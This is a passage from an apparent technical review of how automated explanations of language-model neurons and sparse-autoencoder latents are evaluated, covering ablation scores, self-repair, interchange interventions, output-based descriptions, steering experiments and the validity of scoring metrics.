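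Li and Janson found that the baseline can also change how good a circuit looks. A circuit is a subset of a model's connections thought to carry out a task, and researchers test it by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much the output changes. Other researchers had worked out a circuit for the name-completion task by hand. It looked poor when Li and Janson tested it with mean or resample ablation, because an automatic search found circuits with fewer connections and at least 84% less divergence. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less divergence. The handmade circuit was the same in each test, so much of its apparent failure came from the values used outside it.

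Some replacement values never occur in normal operation. If a neuron outputs 0 on nine tokens in ten and 10 on the rest, its mean is 1, a value it never produces. A simulator that is unsure whether the neuron is firing will predict 5, which the neuron never produces either. Later layers had no training on such values, so their response may be a poor measure of the information the neuron normally supplies. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this when they corrupted a name by adding random noise to the numbers that represent it. Restoring four important attention heads brought the logit difference back to only 0.49, compared with 1.04 when they substituted another name instead. They suspect that the noise also disrupted other parts of the mechanism.

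### When later layers compensate

A wrong activation may leave the output almost unchanged because later parts of the network compensate for it, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose a neuron adds 1.0 to the logit of "Tuesday", and a later layer normally responds by subtracting 0.7. If a program removes the neuron's contribution, the later layer stops subtracting, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In another form of self-repair, a backup component that is normally inactive becomes active and replaces the missing component's contribution.

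McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model completing 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then measured the change in the logit of the model's top answer, both with the other layers held fixed (the direct effect) and with later layers free to respond (the total effect). For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though replacing a layer's output would be expected to disrupt the layers that depend on it as well. Compensation was strongest when a middle layer was replaced, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit.

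Some of this compensation came from another attention layer, which contributed more, and some from MLPs that normally reduce the top answer's logit but now reduced it less. McGrath and colleagues point out that such MLPs respond to the model's internal computations and may have no clear meaning in terms of the input text. This is a problem for neuron explanations generally, because the explainer is given only the text and the activations.

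Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads in several model families and found self-repair on ordinary training text. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens later layers more than made up for the loss. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to normalisation, which rescales the network's running total before the logits are computed. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so normalisation enlarges what is left. Much of the remaining repair came from a few neurons in the last MLP. In Llama-7B, the most active of 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined, though different neurons did this on different prompts.

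More recent work suggests that similar corrections happen even when nobody interferes with the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the network's running total. In five of seven model families, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network partly reversed what the previous layer had added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed it, the next layer often pushed in the direction of the missing contribution. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain OpenAI's results, although Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair in smaller GPT-2 models.

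Patrawala and colleagues also found that this correction depends on the direction of the change. The next layer cancels changes almost completely along some directions and increases them by about half along others. An error of 2 units would shrink to about 0 in the first case and grow to about 3 in the second. A large error in one neuron could therefore affect the output less than a small error in another.

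Self-repair can leave the ablation score unchanged, because it can reduce both divergences in the ratio. A neuron affects the rest of the network along a single direction set by its output weights, so replacing its activation with a simulated or average value produces errors along the same line. If later layers cancelled the same share of every error, the ratio would stay the same. But the share varies between tokens, and it may depend on the size of the error. Suppose the simulation is off by 0.3 and mean ablation by 1.0, and the divergence grows with the square of the error. Without self-repair, the score is 0.91. If later layers correct 70% of the larger error and none of the smaller one, both errors end up at 0.3 and the score falls to 0.

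Compensation by later layers can also hide a gap in an explanation. Suppose a neuron fires on weekdays and on public holidays, and later layers make up for any missing response to holidays. A simulator that uses the explanation "days of the week" and predicts nothing for holidays can get an ablation score of 1, even though it misses half of what activates the neuron. The correlation would reveal the gap if the scoring set mentioned holidays. The same thing can happen when two neurons carry the same signal and either is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, a logic circuit whose output is on when at least one input is on. Replacing either neuron alone changes nothing, so researchers would have to replace both to see that the signal matters.

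Self-repair is rarely complete, so removing an important component usually still has a visible effect. Rushing and Nanda argue that this is often enough to decide whether a component belongs in a circuit, because a few components matter far more than the rest. Self-repair affects the ablation score more, since the score depends on the size of the effect and not just on whether there is one. The self-repair studies removed whole layers or heads, and a model may respond differently to a small error in one neuron.

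### Perfect activations and unknown effects

Even with a perfect measure and no self-repair, a perfect score on the substitution test does not show what a neuron does to the output. If the simulated activations equal the real ones on every token, the altered run is identical to the normal run, so the divergence is zero and the ablation score is 1 for any neuron that affects the output at all.

Two copies of a model could differ only in the sign of one neuron's output weights. If the neuron fires on days of the week, it could make "morning" more likely as the next word in the first copy and less likely in the second. The neuron's activations are the same in both copies because they depend only on earlier layers. With a perfect simulator, the explanation "days of the week" therefore scores 1 in both, even though the neuron has opposite effects and the explanation mentions neither effect. Bills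 and colleagues' warning that their explanations leave out downstream effects thus applies to a perfect ablation score as much as to a perfect correlation.

The substitution test is still useful because real simulations are never perfect, and it weights their errors by their effect on the model's output, which correlation does not. In the earlier example of the missed response to "on", greater sensitivity at that token lowered the ablation score from 0.78 to 0.22 but left the correlation at 0.89. Huang and colleagues observe that few automated methods ablate or edit parts of a model and measure its behaviour, and they regard such measurements as critical for distinguishing information that a neuron encodes from information that the model uses. The substitution test helps with this, because an error that changes the output a lot is evidence that the explanation has missed an activation the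 model depends on, even if the divergence does not show what the model uses it for.

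## Whether the concept named in the explanation drives the model's behaviour

The substitution test is meant to keep a neuron's activations as they are. To find out how the neuron affects the output, researchers have to change its activation and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. For example, if a neuron represents years, giving it the activation it has on another year should change the model's answer to a question about years.

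### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues tested whether the concepts named in OpenAI's explanations drive the behaviour of GPT-2 XL. They used pairs of prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is" and "The year after 2000 is". They ran the model on one prompt, the source, and recorded the neuron's activation. They then ran it on the other prompt, the base, replacing the neuron's activation with the recorded one. This procedure is called an interchange intervention. With 2000 in the source and 2023 in the base, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001 if the rest of the model gets the year from that neuron.

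The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of the $N$ pairs in which the model gives the source's answer:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y(b;\, n=a(s)) = y(s)\,\big]$$

Here $y(s)$ is the model's normal answer to source prompt $s$, $a(s)$ is the neuron's activation on that prompt, and $y(b;\,n=a(s))$ is the answer to base prompt $b$ after the swap. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

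The tasks cover six concepts that appear in about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations, or 27% of the total. Each concept has two tasks, and the table shows one of them.

| Concept | Share of explanations | Example prompt | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles ( | 3.2 |
| Verbs | 9% | They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also | played |
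| Locations | 4% | The capital of Canada is | Ottawa |
| Names of people | 1% | Alice didn't come because | she |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Yesterday was Wednesday, February 1st 2020. Today is | Thursday |
| Plurals | 0.1% | We saw the trees, which | were |

For each task, Huang and colleagues filled the prompt with at least 30 different words and made 256 random pairs from the resulting prompts. They swapped activations at the word that expresses the concept in the first half of the network, and at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, in the second half.

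A concept may depend on many neurons, so they also swapped whole groups at once. They ranked the neurons by the scores of the explanations that name the concept, then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to 100%. For comparison, they also ranked the same neurons randomly and by token-activation correlation, which is highest for neurons that fire on the concept's words in the test prompts and not on the others. If the explanations identify the neurons that the model uses, swapping a small group chosen by explanation score should change more answers than swapping a random group of the same size.

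On most tasks, using the explanations to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random. The explanation ranking beat random choice only for numbers, and even there it fell far short of token-activation correlation. The neurons as a group did contain the information, since swapping all of them had an effect on every task. In the first layer, swapping the 1,280 neurons (20%) with the highest token-activation correlation produced 80% of the full effect, but Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping only one neuron changed the model's answer.

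The correlation ranking had an advantage because it used activations on the test prompts, while GPT-4 had written its explanations from other text. But the ranking found the neurons that mattered using only information about when neurons fire, not about how they affect the output. Accurate information about inputs can therefore help to locate a causal role. This suggests that the explanations failed partly because they describe the inputs badly. Huang and colleagues say the failure did not surprise them, given the low precision and recall they had measured.

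### Whether the explanation or the neuron is at fault

Single neurons may also fail to change the answer because the concept depends on many neurons. In that case, each neuron's explanation could still be right. Huang and colleagues consider this possibility and conclude that individual neurons are probably not the best unit for understanding causal effects.

Suppose the model's logit for "2024" is 5 higher than for "2001", and swapping any one of 100 neurons reduces this lead by 0.1. The answer changes only when more than 50 neurons are swapped, so a single neuron would have an IIA of 0, even though swapping it shifts the logits in the direction the explanation implies. IIA counts only changes of answer, so it misses partial effects that the logit difference would show.

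The swap also tests a stronger claim than many explanations make. "Years, specifically four-digit years" implies that the neuron fires on years, but not that it fires differently on 2000 and 2023. If its activation is 5 on both, swapping the activations changes nothing, even if the model relies on the neuron to recognise that the text contains a year. Huang and colleagues define the test to allow source prompts with an unrelated word, such as "college", but in their experiments they drew all the words from the concept itself. A failed swap is therefore evidence only that the model does not use the neuron to distinguish one year from another.

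These objections are weaker against the comparison with random choice. That comparison involved hundreds of neurons at a time, enough for a shared concept to show its effect, and the correlation ranking succeeded under the same conditions. But the test is fair only for common concepts. Only 0.1% of explanations mention plurals, so even in the smallest group, the top 1% of neurons, most explanations don't mention them. Many explanations name verbs and locations, so for those concepts the poor result is evidence against the explanations.

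Like neurons, several SAE latents can contribute to the same behaviour, although latents were meant to be a better unit. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that a model adopts, points out that removing one latent understates its role when others produce the same behaviour. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found three latents in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, that all seemed to control philosophical language. Suppressing all three sometimes turned recipes and car-repair instructions into sentences with meaningless codes in place of the content. This happened in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 1 of 90 when they suppressed only one of the latents but disturbed the model about as much overall. It happened in none of the 360 texts for which they suppressed other sets of three latents, so the effect was specific to this set.

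### Describing the effect instead of the input

Some units' effects are easier to describe than their inputs. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. No simple phrase describes the text that activates it. An explainer given only activating excerpts has to work out everything that leads the model to predict a word about reputation, while one given the latent's effect on the output only has to identify those words.

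Their method shows the explainer a few prompts and the tokens whose probabilities rise most when a program strengthens the latent. The explainer writes a short description, such as "numbers". To check the description, the subject model continues other prompts, once normally and once with the latent strengthened. A scoring model reads each continuation and estimates how likely the description $z$ is as an account of what the text has in unusual amounts. The intervention score is the average difference in log probability:

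$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(z \mid \text{altered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

If the scoring model gives "numbers" a probability of 0.02 after a normal continuation and 0.10 after an altered one, the difference in log probability is ln 5, or about 1.6. A description unrelated to the effect should score about 0.

A very strong intervention can make the model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted each intervention until it changed the model's output distribution by a set amount, measured by KL divergence, and compared scores only at equal strength. The descriptions scored higher than both descriptions shuffled between latents and descriptions of latents from an untrained SAE. Scores were also higher for latents in later layers, which affect the next token more directly.

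Latents with high fuzzing scores, which measure how well an explanation identifies the activating tokens, tended to have slightly lower intervention scores. Some latents that look uninterpretable from their inputs therefore have a clear effect on the output, and judging them only by an input-based score would miss this. Each latent had a separate description for each score, so the result does not mean that accurate input explanations tend to be wrong about effects.

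### Testing one description against both inputs and outputs

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) applies both kinds of test to the same description. In the input test, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the unit more strongly on average than the other five.

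In the output test, the subject model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at each of four increasingly high activations of the unit, which a program holds fixed. This produces 12 short texts. The researchers produce two more sets of 12 the same way from randomly chosen units, and a judge model has to pick which of the three sets matches the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

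They compared the usual explanations, written from the excerpts that activate a unit most, with two kinds written from its effect:

- VocabProj multiplies the unit's output direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final internal state into logits. The explainer sees the tokens that the direction promotes or suppresses most.
- TokenChange raises the unit's activation on 32 random prompts and shows the explainer the tokens whose logits change most.

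For SAE latents in the main layer-to-layer stream of Gemma-2 2B, the judge picked the right texts 49% of the time when given the usual explanations, 57% with VocabProj and 55% with TokenChange. The usual explanations did better on the input test. The same trade-off appeared across the other models and types of unit, with gaps of up to 15–30% on the output test.

The comparison included Transluce's descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons. Transluce had chosen each description because it had the highest correlation score among many candidates. These descriptions passed the input test for 90% of neurons, compared with 86% for ordinary explanations from top excerpts, 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. On the output test, VocabProj and TokenChange both did better than Transluce's descriptions, although neither method uses activating text. Selecting by correlation score therefore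 gave better descriptions of when a neuron fires, but worse descriptions of its effect than those two methods gave.

Input and output descriptions are often compatible. Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined 100 Gemma latents by hand and found that the two descriptions were similar for 41%. For 23%, they described different parts of a larger pattern. For example, one latent fires on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, which makes sense if it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". For another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for 13% the two had no clear relation. The researchers considered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so unrelated pairs may well be more common among all latents.

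Combining the methods usually gave better results than using any one alone. For Gemma-2, the combined descriptions improved on the best single method by 6–10% on both tests. Output descriptions also helped find inputs for latents that had seemed "dead" because no text in a large dataset activated them. Prompts built from the tokens that these latents promote or suppress activated 62% of those in the main stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. An input-based score can't be calculated for such latents until someone finds text that activates them.

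Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy, and both tests are lenient. The description "animals" could easily pass the input test for a neuron that responds to beagles, since beagles are among the animals a language model would write about. The output test only requires a description to match its own unit better than it matches two random units. The percentages are useful for comparing methods, but a description can pass without being complete.

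### Better input explanations, same effect

An explanation that describes a unit's inputs more accurately might also describe its effect more accurately. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, provide a way to check, because they give each description four separate scores:

- Clarity measures whether text written from the description activates the unit.
- Responsiveness measures whether existing text that contains the concept activates it more than text that doesn't.
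- Purity measures whether the unit's strong activations come only from text that contains the concept.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write about the concept.

For faithfulness, the subject model continues random excerpts with the unit set to several different levels, and a judge model decides which continuations contain the concept. If $R_0$ is the share that do with the unit at zero and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any level, then

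$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If the concept appears in 2% of continuations with the unit at zero and in 20% at the best level, faithfulness is 0.18/0.98, or about 0.18. A score of 1 would mean that some level made the concept appear in every continuation.

Puri and colleagues varied how they produced explanations for SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B. Each row of the table shows the scores before and after one change.

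| Change | Clarity | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no worked examples in the prompt to 20 | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.70 → 0.73 | 0.17 → 0.16 |
| From 5 activating excerpts to 50 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| From Llama-3.1-8B as explainer to GPT-4o | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.73 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| From activating excerpts to the tokens the latent promotes | 0.57 → 0.38 | 0.69 → 0.61 | 0.21 → 0.29 |

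The first three changes helped the explanations describe the inputs better but barely affected faithfulness. Describing the latents by the tokens they promote raised faithfulness but lowered the other scores. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results, and it suggests that more excerpts or a better explainer won't help much if the explainer isn't given information about how the unit affects the model's output.

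High simulation scores did not guarantee good results even on input-side measures. The top 10% of Transluce's neuron descriptions by correlation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and worse purity.

Faithfulness was about 0.01 for neurons in most of the Gemma layers tested, much lower than the 0.17 for latents. Some of this gap probably comes from the procedure, because Puri and colleagues changed neurons and latents in different ways. They multiplied a neuron's existing activation, so a neuron close to zero stayed close to zero at every setting. For a latent, they used multiples of its highest recorded activation, which produce a large change even in text where the latent would normally be inactive. The gap is therefore probably weaker evidence than it seems that a neuron is too small a unit.

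The measure also misses neurons that suppress a concept, since a rare concept can hardly become rarer. Puri and colleagues did not check whether the altered text was still grammatical, so a score could come from a model repeating one word. A low faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a particular explanation is wrong. The lack of improvement across the first three rows is harder to dismiss, because all three used the same latents and procedure.

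### Steering with well-described latents

Steering means changing a unit's activation to influence what a model writes. People often choose which latent to steer by reading its description, so steering is both a practical use of explanations and a test of them. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) call a latent interpretable only if it fires reliably on a human concept and changing the latent changes that concept in the output. They reproduced basic steering results with latents from Llama 3.1, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context.

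*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. A latent's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are also among the tokens its direction promotes. Its output score measures how much strengthening the latent raises the probability of those promoted tokens. In Gemma-2, latents in early layers had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in late layers had the reverse. Moderate steering with one early latent, which fires on the word "primary", had no noticeable effect. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school".

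A latent with a low input score can still have a good explanation. A latent that fires on "her" and promotes "hair" would have an input score of zero, even if "her" described its activations perfectly. Arad and colleagues show that latents rarely promote the same words that activate them, so it is a mistake to read "fires on X" as "produces X".

Arad and colleagues' output score is useful for choosing latents. On AxBench, which scores steering methods from 0 to 2, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave average scores of 0.55 and 0.47 in two layers of Gemma-2-9B. The paper claims a two- to threefold improvement by comparing these averages with AxBench's own SAE results of 0.19 and 0.14. But in Arad and colleagues' rerun, unfiltered latents scored 0.29 and 0.39, so filtering alone improved the scores by 86% in one layer and 21% in the other.

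In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and scored each SAE by how accurately a judge could use its latents' descriptions to predict which passages activate them. They then compared these scores with how well each SAE steered the model's output. The rank correlation was 0.30, which means that the SAE with higher-scoring explanations also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When they steered only with latents chosen for their strong effect on the model's next-token distribution, the correlation fell to about zero.

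Those figures compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a latent with a better explanation steers better than others in the same SAE. Tan, He and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *SAEScientist-Bench*, where they asked AI agents to find the best latent for each of 20 concepts among the 131,072 latents in a layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agents could write test passages and see which latents responded, but they could not steer the model. The researchers then measured how well each chosen latent separated examples of the concept from similar text, such as Portuguese text from English text about Portuguese, and how much steering with it increased the concept in the model's writing.

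The latents chosen by Kimi K3 scored 92.9 out of 100 for separating the texts, close to the 98.9 for latents chosen by experts. On steering, they scored 30.3, compared with the experts' 57.8. No other agent scored above 31.5. The agents had found latents that respond to the right concept, but steering with many of them did little to make the model produce it.

The experts' latents did well on both measures, so a latent can both activate on a concept and promote it in the model's output. The comparison somewhat favours them on steering, since some came from public collections of latents already known to steer well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly finds that the latents whose activations track a behaviour most closely are often not the best ones for producing it.

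In a driving model, what activated a latent matched its effect on the output more closely. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited road images by changing a green light to red or adding a stop sign or pedestrian. Latents whose activations rose more after an edit also tended to cause more braking when strengthened. The study selected latents that responded strongly to each edit, so the result may not hold for the rest. Braking is also easier to predict than a change in writing, because a red light has one obvious consequence for a driver, while a word can have many different continuations.

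Even when steering works, its effect can depend on how strongly it is applied. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a latent in Gemma-2-2B that fires most strongly when the model says that, as an AI, it has no personal feelings. Suppressing the latent reduced the share of answers with such disclaimers from 97% to 61%, as the label would suggest. But the model also referred to itself as "we" in every answer, compared with 6% before, which would be hard to predict from the label. The text was otherwise about as varied and coherent as normal.

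The effect of steering a similar latent in Qwen3-1.7B contradicted its label more directly. Strengthening the latent should have produced more disclaimers, but the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 88% to 34%, and the model started to write like a contemplative philosopher. This case is less clear, because only 12 of the 96 steered answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual checks for broken text had flagged none of the steered answers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then searched the 50 Qwen latents most closely tied to this style of writing for the same kind of switch and found no other coherent example. Much of the text at the relevant steering strengths was too repetitive to judge, so the search could not establish how common such switches are.

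## Whether high-scoring explanations predict when the neuron fires

An explanation that is a poor guide to steering may still accurately describe when a neuron fires, which is all that OpenAI's explainer was given evidence about. This more modest claim can be tested by taking the explanation literally and checking whether the neuron fires on everything that fits it and on nothing else. Huang and colleagues ran this test on explanations that had already scored well, in addition to swapping activations between prompts.

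### Inputs that fit and inputs that activate

Huang and colleagues treat an explanation as a set of strings. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003". In principle, the set also includes endless paraphrases such as "the year before 2002", so a test has to use a finite selection. The explanation is correct if the neuron's activation is above zero on every string in the set and on no other string in the test.

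The researchers drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. If the neuron doesn't fire on such a sentence, the explanation has wrongly predicted that it would. The researchers also searched a large body of text for tokens that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

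The neuron that OpenAI's data explains as "days of the week" shows both kinds of error:

| Sentence | Fits the explanation | Neuron fires |
|---|---|---|
| I have a music class every Wednesday evening | Yes | Yes |
| Thursday is usually reserved for grocery … | Yes | No |
| Philadelphia is where the Declaration of Independence … | No | Yes |

Across the 300 neurons, average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The neurons did not fire on more than a third of the inputs that fitted their explanations, and half of the inputs that activated them did not fit. The F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, averaged 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so the real explanations contain information about their neurons. But the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it did not help distinguish the better explanations from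 the worse ones.

Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. Huang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the activations of up to 16 neurons with similar explanations. F1 rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. However, a classifier trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so most of that performance did not depend on the explanations.

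### "2000 and 2001"

A high correlation score and a low precision are compatible, and Huang and colleagues give an argument to show why. Take a neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation predicts is wrong. The five top excerpts in OpenAI's scoring set all contain "2000", so the simulator makes a mistake only if "2001" turns up somewhere. If a fraction $p$ of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

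$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the random excerpts contains it is about 0.05%. In the other 99.95% of cases, the simulator has no chance to be wrong on the random excerpts, so a wrong explanation can score a perfect 1. In a test set built from the explanation, half the sentences would contain "2001", and precision would be 0.5.

The argument leaves out the five top excerpts, which are more likely than random text to mention "2001" because neighbouring years often appear together. If one in ten passages about 2000 also mentions 2001, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five does. But one or two mentions may not lower the score much. Suppose each top excerpt contains "2000" once, the neuron's activation there is 10, and the simulator predicts 10 for both years and 0 for every other token. With one "2001" among the 640 tokens,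 the score is still 0.91. It is 0.84 with two and falls below 0.8 only with three. An explanation that is half wrong could therefore qualify for the group of 1,700 even if "2001" appeared twice in the scoring set.

An explanation that is too narrow can also score well. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on "2000" and 4 on "pizza", and the explanation mentions only the year. The five top excerpts will all contain "2000", and five random ones will almost never mention pizza. The explanation can therefore score 1 even though it misses one of the two words that activate the neuron.

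### What the test counts as firing

Huang and colleagues' test has weaknesses too. It counts any activation above zero as firing, so an activation of 0.05 has the same weight as one of 5. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on 14 of 20 sentences that fit its explanation, 0 on the other six, and 0.05 on 14 unrelated words. Precision is 0.70, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.58, which is close to the published averages. If only activations above 1 counted, recall would rise to 1 and F1 to 0.82.

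A higher threshold would not always help the explanation. If six of the 14 activations on fitting sentences were also faint, raising the threshold would cut precision to 0.40 and leave F1 at 0.57. The paper reports results for only one threshold, so it doesn't show which case is more common. At least some of the unpredicted firing is strong. One neuron's explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "negligible impact" and "drastic impact", and the neuron's activations covered much the same range for big changes as for small ones.

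The threshold also affects how to interpret the correlation of −0.1. The original score depends mainly on a neuron's peaks, while F1 treats all positive activations alike, so the two would differ somewhat even if both came from the same text. The sample also makes a weak correlation more likely, because every explanation in it scored between 0.8 and 1. A measure that separates good explanations from bad ones over its whole range may fail to do so within a narrow band at the top. With 300 neurons, the true correlation within the band could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.21 to 0.01. The result is good evidence against preferring an explanation that scores 0.95 to one that scores 0.82, but it doesn't suggest that explanations scoring 0.9 are no better than those scoring 0.2, since the researchers didn't test any low scorers.

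Another limitation is that the 20 listed words count equally, however common they are. Suppose a neuron fires on "red" and "blue" but not on "magenta" and "violet". The explanation "colour-related words" would have a precision of 0.5 on those four words, but a much higher precision in ordinary text, where "red" and "blue" are far more common. The published precision measures whether the phrase is true as a general statement, so the explanation may predict activations on typical text more reliably than 0.64 suggests.

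### Two checks on the measures themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measures used to score explanations instead of the explanations themselves. They showed that 19 seemingly different earlier studies all compare two lists of numbers. One list contains the unit's activation on each input. The other contains a label for each input, from a person, a dataset or a simulator, that records how far the concept in the explanation is present. The score is a function of the two lists, and the researchers compared 18 such functions.

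They then damaged the labels for each unit's best-fitting concept in two ways. In the missing labels test, each positive label has a 50% chance of becoming zero, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that fires on all cats. The extra labels test, the broadening described earlier, doubles the number of labelled inputs to imitate an explanation that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that fires on dogs. A usable measure should give a lower score after either change. To pass, a measure's score had to fall by more than 0.001, with its full range scaled to 1, in over 90% of cases, both for real units and for simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

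The middle columns of the table below show how the score of such a perfect unit changes if it fires on 100 of 100,000 inputs. Its score before the damage is 1 on every measure. The last two columns show the share of real units from vision and language models whose score fell in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests.

| Measure | Score with half the labels missing | Score with twice the labels | Real units: fell with missing labels | Real units: fell with extra labels |
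|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Pearson correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the label and the firing agree. It fails both tests because a rare concept is absent from nearly every input, so even a bad explanation is right on almost all of them. AUC is the probability that an activating input has a higher label than a non-activating one, with ties counting as half. A hundred wrong labels hardly change it when there are 99,900 non-activating inputs. The mean activation difference is the average activation on labelled inputs minus the average on unlabelled ones. If half the labels are removed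 at random, the inputs that keep their labels have the same average as before, and those that lose them are too few to raise the average of the unlabelled inputs.

Correlation passes because inputs that neither fit the explanation nor activate the unit have little influence on it. Let $p_a$ be the share of inputs that activate a unit with only two activation levels, $p_c$ the share that fit the explanation, and $p_{ac}$ the share that do both. If all three are small, then

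$$r = \frac{p_{ac}-p_a p_c}{\sqrt{p_a(1-p_a)\,p_c(1-p_c)}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_{ac}}{p_c}\cdot\frac{p_{ac}}{p_a}} = \sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}$$

Halving either precision or recall therefore lowers a perfect correlation to about 0.71, however rare the concept is. F1 also combines precision and recall, so it passed too. The other measures that passed were cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either). Spearman correlation, which some studies of SAE latents use, failed both tests. It replaces activations with their ranks, and most of the ranks belong to inputs on which the neuron doesn't fire.

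Passing is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the measures on units whose function they knew, such as the output neuron for one class in an image classifier. They used each measure to score every pairing of a unit with a concept, then calculated how well the scores separated the correct pairings from the others, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best, at 0.88, and F1 reached 0.81. They warn that output neurons may not be typical of the neurons inside a network.

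### A sound measure on unrepresentative excerpts

The correlation that passed used inputs drawn uniformly, which limits how far these results support the measure that Huang and colleagues had found uninformative. On a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, the same formula often failed to detect the extra labels, and its result on units with known functions fell from 0.88 to 0.66, slightly below recall's 0.67. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the low F1 scores of explanations with very high scores to the choice of inputs.

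This accounts for the low precision better than for the low recall. The mixture did fairly well on the missing labels test, with scores falling for 88% of real units, which suggests that it can detect explanations that are too narrow. However, that test removes labels at random, including labels on the top-activating inputs, where a missing label lowers the score most. Real explanations are more likely to leave out a neuron's weaker behaviour, like "pizza" in the example above, which rarely appears among the top excerpts. A scoring set can therefore pass the test and still miss these omissions.

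Random excerpts solve the problem only if the sample is large enough, because small samples often contain nothing that activates the unit. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, illustrate this with an SAE latent that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. Giving oversampled excerpts less weight, as the image study with human raters did, removes the bias toward the highest activations, but it can't add an input that was never sampled, such as "2001". Evaluators have to look for inputs that fit the explanation as well as inputs that activate the neuron, as Huang and colleagues did with their two sets of sentences.

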